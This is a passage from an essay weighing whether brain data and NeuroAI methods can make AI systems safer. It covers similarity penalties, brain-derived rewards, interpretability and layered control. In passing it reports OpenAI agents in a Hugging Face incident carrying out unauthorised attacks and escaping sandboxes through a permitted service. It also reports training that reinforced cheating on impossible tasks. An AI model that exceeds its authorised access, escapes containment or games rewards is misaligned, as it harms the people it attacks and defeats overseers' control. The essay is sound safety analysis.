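A similarity penalty is easier to add, since it requires only a layer's activity for a set of inputs. For text, the laboratory could run the model on sentences that volunteers had read in a scanner, average the activity over the words of each sentence, and compare the similarities between sentences in the model with those in the brain. If these sentences made up 1% of each training batch, they would add about 1% to the computation. The laboratory would have to check that later reinforcement learning didn't undo the effect.

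The penalty constrains how a model represents things, but the same representation can lead to opposite actions. Suppose one layer marks authorised requests as +1 and unauthorised ones as −1. If the next layer multiplies this value by 1 and acts on positive results, the model carries out only authorised requests, but if it multiplies by −1, the model carries out only unauthorised ones. The first layer's similarity matrix is identical in both cases. Brain data might help a model tell the two kinds of request apart, but some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had apparently already done so.

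A reward function acts on behaviour more directly. For example, OpenAI reports that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and that training then reinforced the cheating.

For example, suppose a task is impossible, an agent that stops honestly earns 0, and one that cheats has a 5% chance of earning 1. Cheating earns 0.05 on average, so training favours it. A reward of 0.1 for correctly reporting that the task is impossible would reverse this, without any neuroscience. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

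A reward inferred from the brain would have to add something that such graders miss, perhaps a general aversion to harming outsiders. In training, the laboratory could combine the two:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{social}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the social reward counts. The difficulty is calculating $R_{\text{social}}$ for an agent that types commands. Byrnes's proposed circuit starts from faces, voices and other signs of a living person, and a server log contains none of these. Another language model could read the log and estimate how Hugging Face's staff would feel. But the reward would then be only as good as that model's judgment, and the agent could learn to exploit its mistakes.

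After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. A brain-derived reward would have to improve on that, just as a brain-inspired classifier has to improve on adversarial training.

The improvement would also be difficult to measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both findings can be true because the tests put the models in different situations, but a laboratory that relied on only one test could draw the wrong conclusion about a new reward.

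One branch of NeuroAI already works with large language models, though it uses methods from neuroscience rather than brain data. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal activity. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into simpler features, which researchers can then strengthen or weaken to see what changes. In one demonstration, strengthening a feature made a version of Anthropic's Claude keep returning to the Golden Gate Bridge. Mineault and colleagues compare the sparse autoencoder to a technique for analysing recordings of neurons. This work could help with assurance, but the roadmap suggests that AI researchers may already have adopted many of the useful ideas from neuroscience.

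### Safety and capabilities

Brain-inspired research could also make AI systems more capable, which would be a drawback if capabilities grew faster than safety. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroAI has historically focused on capabilities. They prefer proposals that improve safety without greatly increasing capabilities, and consider this a promising niche for the field.

The claim is more convincing for some methods than for others. A V1 front end slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so nobody would add one to make a system more capable. A reward function mostly affects what a system pursues, rather than how capable it is. But any developer would want training that helps a model generalise from fewer examples, and brain-guided fine-tuning of a text model has so far most clearly improved logical accuracy.

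The field's stated aims are mostly about capabilities. *NeuroAI and Beyond* grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, with about seventy researchers and programme managers. It identifies three gaps in current AI: systems can't interact well with the physical world, the way they learn leaves them brittle, and they use too much energy and data. Its goals for the next twenty years include robots that work in unfamiliar human environments, agents that accumulate knowledge for years, and an AI supercomputer that uses less than a kilowatt. It devotes one paragraph to ethics and safety. Anthony Zador, one of its lead authors, also co-wrote the safety roadmap, so the difference in emphasis between the two papers doesn't reflect two opposing camps.

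The paper also describes frontier language models as "impressively robust" within language and says the serious brittleness is in self-driving cars, robots and industrial monitoring. If that is right, the case for brain-like perception is stronger for machines that move around in the world than for chatbots. The July incident doesn't contradict this, because handling an oddly worded request well is a different skill from respecting a limit.

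Some of the paper's proposals would make systems safer. These include robots that pull away from damaging forces, models that represent their own uncertainty, and layered control, in which lower levels with formal safety guarantees limit what a flexible, learned upper level can do. The spinal cord does something similar when it withdraws a hand from a hot surface before the cortex is involved.

The software equivalent of a protective lower layer is a sandbox, an isolated computer that restricts what an agent can reach. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through flaws in a service that the sandboxes allowed them to use. Layered control therefore helps only if the lower layer is secure, which is harder to guarantee for a large network of software than for a robot's joints.

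McCay (2026), in the abstract of a talk with Michael Bain and Avinash Singh, raises a different concern, which he and Bain call the "neural democratisation of AI". Better neurotechnology would produce better models of the brain, and developers might learn from these how to build human-like AI with less data and energy. More companies and countries could then build frontier models, which would make regulation harder. The speakers leave open whether this will happen and whether gains in safety might outweigh it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* treats the same prospect as a benefit, because the cost of current AI concentrates it in a few private organisations. Which view is right depends partly on whether a few large developers would be easier to hold to safety rules than many small ones.

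For now, the side effect is probably small, for the same reason the safety benefit is small. Brain data has helped small networks more than large ones, and frontier developers have plenty of other data. If that changed, the risk and the benefit would probably grow together. Funders have some control over the balance between them. For example, recording how neurons respond to adversarial images is much more specific to robustness than designing new memory systems for agents.

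There is little direct evidence of what people at frontier laboratories think. The roadmap thanks Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, for critical feedback on an early version, but his feedback isn't an endorsement. OpenAI's published response to the Hugging Face incident consists of stronger isolation, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning, more alignment training and better incident procedures, with nothing based on the brain. A company in an emergency will use the tools it already has, so the response is better evidence of whether brain-based methods are ready than of their long-term promise.

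The Amaranth Foundation paid for the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, and the National Science Foundation's workshop shows some government interest in the wider field. Mineault and colleagues see only a "rather narrow" direct path from neural data to robust networks. They are more hopeful that understanding how the brain forms robust representations will inspire new algorithms. They also say that serious work would need computing on the scale of frontier models, which few groups outside the large developers have. If a brain-based method beat adversarial training in an open multimodal model, those developers would have a reason to share their computing.
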